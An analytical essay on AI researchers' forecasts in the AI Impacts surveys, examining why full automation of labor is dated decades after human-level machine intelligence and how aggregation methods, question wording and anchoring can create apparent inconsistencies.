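That survey's main analysis didn't average the curves. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the fitted gamma curves' shape parameters and, separately, the median of their scale parameters, then drew one curve from the two results. They had reasons for this, including evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. But the median shape and the median scale may come from different people, and the combined curve may then resemble nobody's forecast. In this invented example, the medians are in years from now:

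| | Weaker: shape, scale | Weaker: median | Stronger: shape, scale | Stronger: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 2, 20 | 34 | 1.5, 40 | 47 |
| Forecaster 2 | 3, 10 | 27 | 6, 8 | 45 |
| Forecaster 3 | 1, 5 | 3.5 | 1, 6 | 4.2 |
| Combined parameters | 2, 10 | 17 | 1.5, 8 | 9.5 |

All three forecasters put the stronger milestone later at 10%, the median and 90%, but the combined curves put it more than seven years earlier. This can happen only if some of the individual fitted curves cross, and here they cross outside the range of the three answers, where no one was asked for a forecast. If no fitted curves crossed, the stronger milestone would have an equal or larger shape and scale for every forecaster, and the combined curves would keep the right order. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median year was about the same as with averaged curves, but the combined curve was steeper,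 so the other percentiles differed more.

The forecasts for the two milestones also need to be aggregated the same way. The average and the median of the same answers can differ by 20 points, as in the earlier example of three people with chances of 10%, 20% and 90%. An analyst who compared an average from one survey with a median from another could therefore find a 20-point violation even if both surveys asked about the same event and got the same answers. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, also distinguishes averaging the probabilities for each year from averaging the years for each probability. If each person's forecasts are in the right order, both methods preserve that order, but averaging the years tends to produce a narrower curve, so the two shouldn't be mixed.

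Finally, some dates are conditional on the milestone arriving at all. The forum post *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* notes that people who speak of a "two-year timeline" may mean the median, or the average over only those cases in which AGI arrives. An average over all cases is undefined once "never" has any probability. Conditional dates don't have to obey the ordering constraint, even when both dates are conditional. Suppose that a forecaster sees two possibilities:

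| Probability | Weaker milestone | Stronger milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2030 | 2031 |
| 60% | 2100 | Never |

The stronger milestone arrives in 2031 or not at all, so its median conditional on arriving is 2031. The weaker milestone always arrives, and its median is 2100. The forecaster is coherent, because the weaker milestone comes first in both cases. The medians appear to be in the wrong order, by 69 years, because 2031 covers only the 40% case while 2100 covers both. The unconditional median for the stronger milestone is "never", since it has only a 40% chance of arriving.

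Most of these problems can hide a violation as easily as create one. If optimists answer the question about the weaker milestone and pessimists answer the one about the stronger, the published dates may be in the right order even if every respondent would have put the two milestones in the wrong order.

### Why a gap question can give a different answer

Some forecasters also answer a gap question, such as how many years will pass between a weak form of AGI and a stronger one. It is tempting to check the answer by subtracting one median year from the other, as *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* does. But the two numbers don't have to match. Take a forecaster who considers three scenarios equally likely:

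| Scenario | Weaker milestone | Stronger milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year |
| 2 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| 3 | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |

The median year is 2028 for the weaker milestone and 2031 for the stronger, the middle one of 2027, 2031 and 2040. The medians are 3 years apart, but the median gap between the milestones is 1 year. The forecaster is coherent, since all the figures come from the same three scenarios. The 3-year and 1-year figures differ because the medians come from different scenarios, 2028 from scenario 2 and 2031 from scenario 3, and subtracting them gives a gap that occurs in none of the three.

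Averages don't have this problem. The average dates, 2028 and about 2032.7, are 4.7 years apart, which is also the average of the three gaps. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) states that the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, which is not generally true of medians. Averages would therefore make answers to a gap question easy to check, but forecasts of "never" make the averages meaningless.

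Forecasts of the two dates alone also aren't enough to recover the median gap, because they don't show which date for one milestone goes with which date for the other. *Limits of Approximating the Median Treatment Effect* (2024) proves the corresponding result for experiments, where researchers can estimate the average effect from separate groups but not the median individual effect.

The two sets of dates still limit the median gap a coherent forecaster can report, and *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the best possible limits for the general case. In the example, the stronger milestone can arrive in 2027 only if the weaker one arrived in 2026, because the other dates for the weaker milestone are later. The remaining dates can be matched in two ways. Pairing 2028 with 2040 and 2030 with 2031, as in the table, gives a median gap of 1 year. Pairing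 2028 with 2031 and 2030 with 2040 gives gaps of 1, 3 and 10 years, with a median of 3. If a forecaster divides the probability between the two arrangements, the median still lies between 1 and 3 years. An answer of 1 year is therefore consistent with the forecaster's dates, but an answer of 5 years is not.

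## How far apart do researchers date all tasks and all occupations?

AI Impacts has published dates for both HLMI and FAOL from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of its survey. In each round, the median year for FAOL was more than 60 years later than for HLMI. In its blog summary of the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote that the two questions had "as always" got very different answers. In October 2025, it described the results of a fourth round, from 2024, as "coming soon", but they don't appear to have come out since.

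### The dates in each round

The first two rounds, in 2016 and 2022, went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2016, 352 people took part, a somewhat higher share of those invited than in 2023. The 2022 round went to only a random half of the previous year's authors, because the other half were assigned to a different survey. It had 738 participants, or 17% of those contacted.

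For 2023, Grace and colleagues added four more venues and found email addresses for 20,066 people, of which 1,607 did not work. They first offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone and got 2,778 participants, or 15% of those with working addresses. In all three rounds, questions were randomly assigned to participants.

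| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the median years | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

The 2016 counts include answers later removed in data cleaning. Grace and colleagues also give that round's FAOL median as 2136, but the two-year difference hardly matters because the median is based on fewer than 100 answers.

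If HLMI entails FAOL, no FAOL date in the table should be later than the HLMI date for the same round and probability, but all six are. In the 2023 round, FAOL is 10 years later than HLMI at 10% probability and 69 years later at 50%. Relative to how far away the dates were in 2023, the two gaps are about the same size. At 10%, the forecast wait was 4 years for HLMI and 14 for FAOL, which is 3.5 times as long. At 50%, the waits were 24 and 93 years, a ratio of 3.9.

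Between 2022 and 2023, the gap between the medians shrank from 104 years to 69 because researchers came to expect both milestones sooner, not because their answers became more consistent. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 to 93, a drop of a little over a third in both cases, so FAOL stayed almost four times as far away as HLMI. In 2016 it had been 2.7 times as far away, though the small FAOL group makes that ratio uncertain.

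The new venues don't seem to have caused the change. Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the added venues. The two groups' median dates differed by about six years for FAOL and about three months for HLMI.

### What respondents wrote in 2023

The dates in the table come from averaging curves fitted to respondents' answers. Adamczewski also tabulated the raw answers. The first of his two sets comes from the fixed-probabilities format, where people gave a number of years. The brackets show the 15th to 85th percentiles, the middle 70% of answers.

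| Probability | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years (2 to 20) | 40 years (10 to 100) |
| 50% | 20 years (7 to 50) | 70 years (20 to 200) |
| 90% | 50 years (15 to 100) | 100 years (35 to 500) |

The typical respondent in the HLMI group gave a 90% chance that machines could do every task within 50 years, while the typical respondent in the FAOL group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation within 70 years.

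In the fixed-years format, people gave probabilities:

| Time from the survey | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
| 40 years | 50% (10% to 95%) | Not asked |
| 50 years | Not asked | 10% (0% to 60%) |

A median of 0% means that at least half of the group ruled out FAOL within ten years. Almost nobody ruled out HLMI within 40 years, and about 85% of the group gave it at least a 10% chance.

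Since these are raw answers, neither the gamma curves nor the averaging can have created the gap. It was there in what people wrote.

### The size of the violation

The longest time span was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, so the last two rows of the table are not about the same date. They can still reveal a violation. For anyone who is coherent and accepts that HLMI entails FAOL,

P(FAOL within 50 years) ≥ P(FAOL within 40 years) ≥ P(HLMI within 40 years)

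The first step holds because a cumulative forecast never falls, and the second is the ordering constraint. If everyone in the population satisfied both, the median answer for FAOL within 50 years would be at least as high as the median answer for HLMI within 40 years, apart from sampling error. The HLMI figure is 50%, so the FAOL figure should be at least 50%, but it is 10%, which is at least 40 points too low.

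The true shortfall is probably larger, and the respondents less consistent, than the 40-year option makes it appear. If the survey had asked about HLMI within 50 years, the answers would presumably have been higher than those for 40, leaving a wider gap between them and the FAOL figure.

At least about 30% of respondents would have given an incoherent pair of answers, though the exact share can't be calculated from the medians. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 54.6% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 24.7% chance within 50. One person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points, so an average gap of about 30 points requires at least about 30% of respondents to give HLMI the higher chance. The answers for 20 years ahead give a lower minimum of 22%.

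The people who answered in years provide a separate estimate. About 85% of the HLMI group expected at least a 50% chance of HLMI within 50 years. At most half of the FAOL group expected the same for FAOL, because their median date for a 50% chance was 70 years away. So even if the two sets of answers overlapped as much as possible, at least 35% of people would have put the 50% point for HLMI within 50 years and the one for FAOL later.

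Both minimums could be far below the real share, and both depend on the premise that HLMI entails FAOL.

### Compared with other differences in the survey

The question format doubled the predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from 17 years among people who filled in years to 34 among people who filled in probabilities. Asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadrupled the predicted wait, from 24 years to 93.

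Respondents' backgrounds made less difference than either of these factors. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in both answer formats, and the effect of the format adds to it. The median respondent who was asked about tasks and answered in years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. The median respondent who was asked about occupations and answered in probabilities gave FAOL a 2% chance within the same period. If HLMI and FAOL are two descriptions of one event, a typical researcher's estimate for 2043 could be anywhere from 2% to 50%, depending on which version of the questionnaire they received.

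### Why 2116 is a fragile date

Adamczewski plotted the distribution of probabilities from respondents' individual fitted curves in particular years. For FAOL in 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents had very low probabilities, and a few had much higher ones. In 2080 and 2100 there were two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Probabilities for HLMI also varied widely, but never formed two such clusters.

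The average therefore reaches 50% around 2116 because one camp thinks machines will almost certainly be able to do every occupation by then and the other thinks they almost certainly won't. Few people in either camp would put the chance near 50%. Some of this polarization may come from the gamma curves, which can turn a 90% answer into near-certainty. But the raw answers are also far apart. The middle 70% of answers for when the chance reaches 50% range from 20 to 200 years away.

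Because opinion is split this way, the median year depends on how many people are in each camp, and small changes can move it by years. When Adamczewski reran the original method with new code, FAOL's median was 2110 instead of 2116, while HLMI's stayed at 2047.

The gap in percentage points is steadier. In his rerun, the FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve was just above 50%, and 50% in 2110, when the HLMI curve was at 80%. The curves were therefore about 30 points apart on both dates. "About 30 points for most of the century's second half" is less striking than "69 years", but it would change less if somebody repeated the survey.

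### What the data cleaning could have changed

These figures omit some answers, and the team altered others. The biggest change was to answers of "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years in 2023 and, in 2022, as the highest number of years that any other respondent had given. They report that the choice of upper limit made no difference to their analysis, as one would expect, because a curve that takes either a million or 100 million years to reach 50% is practically at zero in 2116.

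"Never" was also rare. Among the 875 people who answered the HLMI question in years, a single "never" would have added about 114,000 years to the average time to a 50% chance. The average was 1,310 years, so none of them can have answered "never" for that probability. In the FAOL group, about three "never" answers account for the huge average. Three people out of roughly 390 lower the group's averaged curve by less than one percentage point, so they can't explain why FAOL is dated so late. People who think FAOL is impossible could also enter 0% three times in the fixed-years format, and recoding didn't affect those answers.

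The team also discarded answers, and the largest groups in 2023 were 568 incomplete answers and 555 answers, from 206 people, in which the probability of a milestone fell over time. They removed another 117 because the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Someone who enters 50%, 30% and 20% for 10, 20 and 50 years has probably divided 100% among three periods instead of giving the chance of reaching the milestone by each date. The team also removed 116 answers that lacked a usable number.

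The discarded answers made up less than 8% of the 17,793 answers about milestones, and it would take many more to close the gap between FAOL and HLMI. Even if the team had discarded one in ten of the FAOL answers in the fixed-years format, and everyone who gave those answers thought FAOL was certain within 50 years, including them would raise the average from about 25% to 32%. That is still more than 20 points below the HLMI average for 40 years.

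The survey excluded the 206 people with falling probabilities, who were 7.5% of those who answered milestone questions. It did not exclude people for putting HLMI and FAOL in the wrong order, a mistake that at least 30% of respondents would have made if HLMI entails FAOL.

There were good reasons for this. A probability that falls over time is impossible however the question is read, but the order of HLMI and FAOL depends on what counts as a task. No respondent dated both, so the team had no individual contradictions to remove. It could have checked respondents' FAOL dates against their dates for single occupations, but the published exclusions include no such check.

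### What Grace and colleagues concluded

The survey team reports both median years in the abstract and discusses the difference, which they call surprising, in a separate section. They write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap". They also write that, to the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the difference would seem to be a framing effect.

Grace and colleagues are less sure that the two are the same event. Their January 2024 preprint refers at one point to its discussion as "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL", but the discussion itself has a more neutral title and calls the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable". It lists several possible causes of the gap, from the order of the questions to respondents thinking about adoption. The October 2025 journal version keeps only the differences in the questionnaire itself. Neither version tests any of these explanations.

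Grace and colleagues also don't choose between 2047 and 2116, although two comparisons in the paper make 2116 look like the outlier. For the first, they asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. They then projected each area forward at the same pace. The median projection reached human level after 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The projection should be an overestimate, because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

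The projection is weak evidence, though, as the team acknowledges. An area might be a method such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. No particular number of areas has to reach human level before machines can do every task. Respondents also judged fields they knew well, and these don't cover all human work.

The second comparison is with forecasts from outside the survey. Grace and colleagues list the median years from judgment-based forecasts of AGI or of AI that transforms the economy, including 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and 2060 from the individual forecaster with the latest date. HLMI's 2047 falls within the range of these forecasts, while FAOL's 2116 is more than half a century later than any of them. Most of them concern milestones that fall short of automating every occupation, so a coherent forecaster might date FAOL later. But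 HLMI is also more demanding than most of those milestones, and its date is still within the range.

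## Do researchers date one job or task later than all of them?

FAOL covers every occupation, so anyone who dates the automation of surgery after FAOL has made a mistake. Unlike a comparison of HLMI with FAOL, this one doesn't require a view on what counts as a task.

In the AI Impacts survey, respondents in the full automation of labor (FAOL) group estimate when four occupations will be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then estimate when all occupations will be. FAOL comes after all four in the 2023 aggregates, as it logically must, but not in one part of the 2016 sample.

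### The 2016 regional table

In their report on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues split the dates by where respondents had been undergraduates. The figures are years from 2016 until the aggregate forecast reaches 50%:

| | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
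| All occupations (FAOL) | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

Eleven of the twelve comparisons with FAOL are in the right order. The exception is that people who had studied in Asia dated AI researcher 4.8 years later than FAOL. A misprint is unlikely, because the original table also lists the differences between North America and Asia, and these match both forecasts.

The two figures come from roughly 30 people, because only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and about 30% of respondents had studied in Asia. A small sample alone would not put the figures in the wrong order. If the same people answered both questions and each of them was coherent, their averaged curves would be in the right order at any sample size.

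But some respondents skip questions. The AI researcher question was the most skipped in the 2023 survey, and Grace and colleagues report that almost 10% of those who saw it in the fixed-probabilities format left it blank. In a group of 30, losing one person whose curve is close to 0% or 100% moves an average of 50% by almost 2 percentage points. The overall FAOL curve for 2016 rose from 10% to 50% over 102 years, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. If the curve for the Asian group was about as flat, one missing answer could account for nearly the whole reversal.

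Curve fitting could also have produced this result. In the fixed-years format, people gave probabilities for at most 50 years ahead, so the gamma curves' values for the 2120s are extrapolated. Suppose someone gives AI researcher a 10%, 20% and 32% chance within 10, 25 and 50 years, and FAOL a 0%, 2% and 30% chance. FAOL correctly has the lower probability all three times. Yet the gamma curves fitted to these answers cross soon after 50 years, and at 100 years they are at about 49% for AI researcher and 91% for FAOL.

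The reversal is therefore too small, and too dependent on how the data were processed, to count as an ordering violation. Only the individual answers could show whether anyone in the group contradicted themselves.

### The occupation that people expect to be last

The later rounds allow a much better test. After dating the four occupations, each person in the 2023 FAOL group named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and dated that too. Only then did they date FAOL. One person therefore gave five dates for single occupations and one for all of them, in the same answer format. For every year t that the questions covered, a coherent respondent's answers satisfy

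P(FAOL by t) ≤ the lowest of the five probabilities for single occupations by t

In the fixed-probabilities format, the FAOL date must be at least as late as the latest of the five occupation dates. Testing this requires no fitted curves, averaging or assumptions about tasks. The test also works even though FAOL might include occupations that don't exist yet, since adding occupations can't make FAOL earlier.

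A person's date for full automation of labor (FAOL) should often be strictly later than their date for the last occupation on their list. Someone who gives each of two difficult occupations a 50% chance of being automated by 2070, and doesn't expect both to be automated at the same time, should put the chance that both are automated by then below 50%.

There seems to be no published analysis of whether respondents pass this test. Grace and colleagues sorted the named occupations into categories. The largest was computer and mathematical work, the respondents' own field, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. They also found that, among people who answered in years and with extreme answers trimmed, the 50% date for the last occupation moved about 32 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the date for FAOL about 38 years closer.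 Both estimates are very uncertain, but they are what one would expect if people treated FAOL as the date when the last occupation becomes fully automatable.

Anyone could run the test, because AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers and Adamczewski has published code for analyzing them. The test is lenient, because the FAOL question comes directly after the question about the last occupation, so people can repeat the date they just gave. A high failure rate would therefore be strong evidence that researchers' forecasts are incoherent, but a low one would be little evidence that their forecasts are coherent when nothing reminds them of the connection.

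### Surgeons and AI researchers compared with HLMI

Single occupations can also be compared with HLMI. The constraint isn't strict here, because it depends on the same premise about tasks and occupations as the step from HLMI to FAOL. But the comparison rules out one possible explanation for the late FAOL date, that a few hard-to-automate occupations delay it.

In 2016, the forecasts for surgery and HLMI were in logical order, with surgery's median year at 2053, eight years before HLMI. The figures differed widely by region. North American graduates put surgery 41 years away and HLMI 74, while Asian graduates put surgery 31.4 years away and HLMI 30, a reversal too small to mean anything. The forecast for the job of AI researcher was already out of order, at 80 years or more in all three regions, compared with 45 years for HLMI in the whole sample.

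By 2023, the forecast for surgery also violated the logical order by falling after HLMI. Grace and colleagues plot the dates for surgeons and AI researchers without printing them, but both come after HLMI in their chart, with AI researcher later. They also write that the date for surgery was later than in the 2016 survey. That earlier date was 2053, so the new one must be at least six years after the 2047 date for HLMI.

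The 2022 results are less clear. Both occupations had later dates than in 2023, but so did HLMI, at 2060. Among people who answered in years, the trimmed dates moved about 22 years closer between the two rounds for AI researcher and about 6 for surgery. Adding those years back puts the 2022 date for AI researcher in the mid-2070s at the earliest, well after HLMI. The 2022 date for surgery becomes about 2059 at the earliest, so it could have come before or after HLMI.

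In 2023, researchers forecast a later date for AI doing one job, surgery, than for AI doing every task (HLMI), and surgery is far from the hardest job they could think of. The difficulty of the last few occupations may explain why they dated FAOL later than surgery, but it can't explain why they dated surgery later than HLMI.

### The Millennium Prize task

One of the 39 single tasks in the 2023 survey was also forecast to come after HLMI. The task was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics and "solve one without more input from humans". The survey's main example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Grace and colleagues report a median of 27 years for this task (2050) and 24 years for HLMI (2047). The next latest task, routinely proving theorems fit for top journals, had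 a median of 22 years.

Only three years separate the two dates, though taken literally they mean researchers expected machines to do everything better than people before they could solve this one mathematical problem. About 250 people dated the problem, and an average of 250 widely scattered answers is typically off by about 2 percentage points, which shifts the date by roughly two years near the middle of a curve like this. Most of the 1,714 people who dated HLMI can't have been asked about the problem, so the two dates are weak evidence of what any one person believed.

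The background assumptions also differ, since only the HLMI question ruled out a major disruption to science. If the probability for the mathematical problem rises by about one percentage point a year, it is about 47% in 2047, when the probability for HLMI reaches 50%. A respondent who saw a 6% chance of disruption could consistently hold both views, since 94% of 50% is 47%.

A deeper objection is that HLMI doesn't entail the task if the problems are beyond any human. Any particular problem might be, but it is hard to believe that all of them are. Grigori Perelman had already solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, in the early 2000s, and the task requires solving only one problem from a list that could be much longer than seven.

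The objection is stronger if it concerns time. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could accomplish it in less than a year. Suppose human mathematicians would need another 50 years to solve the easiest problem on the list, and a machine would need 10. The machine would clearly be better than the mathematicians, but the task would not be feasible by the survey's definition. A forecaster who reasoned this way could coherently date the task after HLMI.

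### The proofs of 2026

AI produced proofs of several famous open problems in 2026. In November, it produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems. The researchers' median forecast for solving such a problem was 27 years, but AI did it in three.

Whether this proof completes the survey's task depends on the phrase "without more input from humans". The proof would qualify if the system received the problem and returned the proof itself, but not if mathematicians suggested the strategy or repaired steps. Even then, the task might count as feasible, because a laboratory would only have to be capable of getting an AI to produce such a proof without human help within a year. Either way, the forecast of 2050 now looks far too late.

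Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes forecasts by LEAP, a panel of AI experts, on an easier version of the question. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the panel put it at 81% and the most pessimistic quarter at 30%. The Riemann proof counts under this wording however much help the AI had.

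HLMI has not arrived, since machines still can't do every physical task better and more cheaply than people. The mathematical problem has therefore come first, or very nearly so, which is the order the constraint requires and the reverse of the survey's forecast. This shows that the 2023 respondents misjudged how hard the problem would be for AI, not that they were incoherent. They judged mathematics in general similarly, forecasting that AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem.

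### Extinction from one cause and from any cause

The survey also contains a part-and-whole comparison that involves no dates or fitted curves. It asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with three different wordings for three random groups. These are the 2023 results:

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
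|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Someone might also use an obedient AI to design a deadly virus. The probability of extinction from loss of control should therefore be no higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general, but the median estimate was twice as high. The 2022 round had the same medians, 5% for AI advances in general (149 people) and 10% for loss of control (162 people). This resembles the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a more specific description to be more probable than a general one.

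The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it is. Many researchers gave round answers of exactly 5% or 10%. The share who answered at least 10% was 47% for the general question and 51% for the specific one, so a shift of 4 points moved it past one half and doubled the median. The means differ by only 3.2 points. That is 2.7 times the standard error in 2023, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it proves only that at least about 3% of researchers would have given an incoherent pair of answers. The corresponding minimum for HLMI and FAOL was about 30%.

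Adding a time limit, by contrast, gave logically consistent results. Extinction within 100 years can't be more likely than extinction at any time, and its mean estimate was lower, with the same median.

AI Impacts uses this kind of logic when it summarizes the results. It reasons that people who give at least 5% to a specific version of the risk should also give at least 5% to the risk as a whole, and concludes that the median researcher's figure is 5% or more. The same argument applied to the question about control would give 10% or more. The people who were asked the general question didn't answer that way, so the conclusion describes what researchers would believe if their beliefs were coherent.

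Answers from largely the same people contain a larger reversal. Nearly all respondents divided 100% among five long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst category a mean of 9%, and 38% of them gave it at least 10%. Human extinction should fall within that category, but the mean answers to all three extinction questions were higher. If those who answered the general extinction question were typical of the whole sample, at least 9% of them gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 10% or more but gave extremely bad outcomes less than 10%.

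Some respondents may have had a reason to give both answers. The question about long-run effects was conditional on HLMI existing, so the answers were coherent for someone who thought weaker AI was the greater danger. They were also coherent for someone who didn't regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad. The answer format probably mattered more, because spreading 100% over five categories leaves less for the worst one than a question about extinction alone.

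## Why do tasks and occupations get such different dates?

The survey team and several commentators have suggested reasons why researchers date FAOL so much later than HLMI. Some of these reasons imply that researchers had different events in mind when they answered the two questions, so their answers would not be inconsistent. Others imply that researchers gave two answers to what was really one question. Several causes may each explain part of the 69-year gap.

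### The clause about disruption

Only the HLMI question ruled out a major disruption to science, so someone who expects a world war or a collapse of research could give a later date for FAOL without contradiction. If enough respondents reasoned this way, the inconsistency would disappear.

They would have to be very gloomy, though. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 12.3% chance. If HLMI entails FAOL, these figures are compatible only if, roughly,

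P(no disruption within 20 years) ≤ 12.3% / 34.7% ≈ 35%

For the clause to explain the whole gap of 22 percentage points between the two answers, the average respondent would have to see about a two-in-three chance of a major disruption by 2043. With a more ordinary 20% chance, the clause would explain about 7 of those points.

Respondents' answers in the rest of the survey were not this pessimistic. The questions about single tasks had no clause about disruption, so people who feared one should also have given late dates for the harder tasks. But Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of AI wiring a house within 17 years, and of AI researching and writing a good machine-learning paper within 19. AI itself might cause the disruption before reaching either milestone, but respondents gave an average chance of only 14.4% that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century.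 Milder disruptions would count too, but that figure is still far below two in three. Jeffrey Heninger, who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 rounds but had little to do with the survey, doubts that most respondents read the questions closely enough for the clause to matter.

### Capability and adoption

Respondents may have dated HLMI by when machines could do the work and FAOL by when machines would actually be doing it, in which case their dates would be consistent. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without workers. Grace and colleagues thought this reading was possible based on their testing of the questions, even though they had told respondents to think about feasibility.

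The dates for single occupations count against the explanation that respondents were thinking of adoption when they dated FAOL. They dated these occupations just before FAOL, under the same instruction, and put truck driver about 12 years away. Replacing practically every truck driver in 12 years would be extraordinarily fast, so they presumably meant that machines would be able to do the driving. They also dated AI researcher later than truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. If they had been thinking of adoption, they would probably have dated AI researcher early, because an AI laboratory could put an automated researcher to work at once, while a trucking company has to replace its vehicles and a hospital has to satisfy regulators. The explanation works only if respondents thought about capability for five occupations in a row and then switched to adoption for the question about all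 occupations.

Seventy years is also a long time for firms to leave better and cheaper machines unused. The economist Jakub Growiec argues that, because of competition, FAOL should come only slightly later than HLMI, even if FAOL means adoption. A firm that automates everything except its chief executive can move only as fast as that person, and a rival that automates the chief executive too can drive it out of the market.

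In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the contrast between the two dates "makes no sense", but allows that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job. If FAOL required adoption, a single permanent ban would prevent it. This could explain a very late date for all occupations. It could hardly explain the late date for AI researchers, because few people would think of protecting their jobs by law.

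### What the word "task" brings to mind

"Task" may suggest something smaller than "occupation". Respondents may also have thought of mental work when they read about tasks, but included physical work when they read about occupations. FAOL would then require robots with human dexterity, so it could come later than the date for tasks without contradiction.

The survey gives little support to this explanation. Respondents expected AI to be able to wire a house seven years before HLMI, so adding work of that kind to HLMI should barely delay it. They also didn't think of manual work as the hardest to automate. Of the 312 answers in the five largest categories of occupations to be automated last, only the 56 in healthcare were for a field with a lot of hands-on work, and the building trades weren't among the five.

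The other suggestion is that respondents took "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, such as closing a wound. A surgeon also has to decide whether to operate and deal with complications that nobody described in advance. Under this reading, HLMI would cover only the parts of a job that somebody can specify, and it would no longer entail FAOL.

This suggestion fits the survey results much better. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) warned readers of the first round that a narrow task should get a much earlier date than an occupation with a similar name. If the survey had included the occupation "math researcher", it ought to come later than the task that the survey team had labeled "math research", since "the '-er' is all-important". The 2023 survey included a similar pair. Respondents gave AI an even chance by 2042 of taking a one-sentence research question in machine learning,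 doing the study and writing the paper. Their date for the occupation of AI researcher was 2053 at the earliest. The occupations they expected to come last also fit, because much of what scientists and managers do is decide what needs doing.

A narrow reading of "task" also explains why surgery alone got a later date than "every task", which most of the other suggestions don't. Heninger went through most of these explanations and found none completely satisfactory, but thinks the most likely cause is what people imagine a task to be.

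If so, the researchers were consistent, and 2047 would be their date for machines that can do any well-defined piece of work. They would expect machines that can do everything much later. Heninger points out that a system unable to replace AI researchers falls short of what most people in AI safety mean by AGI. FAOL might therefore be the better of the two milestones for them to watch.

A narrow reading of "task" seems to explain the direction of the gap between the two dates better than its length. AI Impacts asked 282 respondents to suppose that HLMI exists, and their median answer was a 60% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within 30 years. People who thought of HLMI as a machine for well-specified work, with whole professions another 70 years away, would not give that answer. The answer doesn't strictly contradict a 70-year gap, because the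 median of a gap can differ from the gap between two medians.

### The examples that came first

Dating five single occupations first may have made respondents more pessimistic about FAOL. Psychologists call this anchoring, a pull toward a number one has just considered. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed subjects a spinning wheel that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The subjects then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for people who had seen 65.

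Grace attributed the gap in the first round to the example jobs, writing that asking about them "massively changes" the forecasts. In the raw 2016 answers, the median chance within 20 years was 10% when respondents were asked about HLMI directly, and 0.01% when they were asked about all occupations after the example jobs.

Heninger adds that a similar effect may have occurred in the HLMI group. He says these respondents first dated four of the 39 narrow tasks, most of which had median dates within ten years, so they may have taken "every task" to mean more tasks like these.

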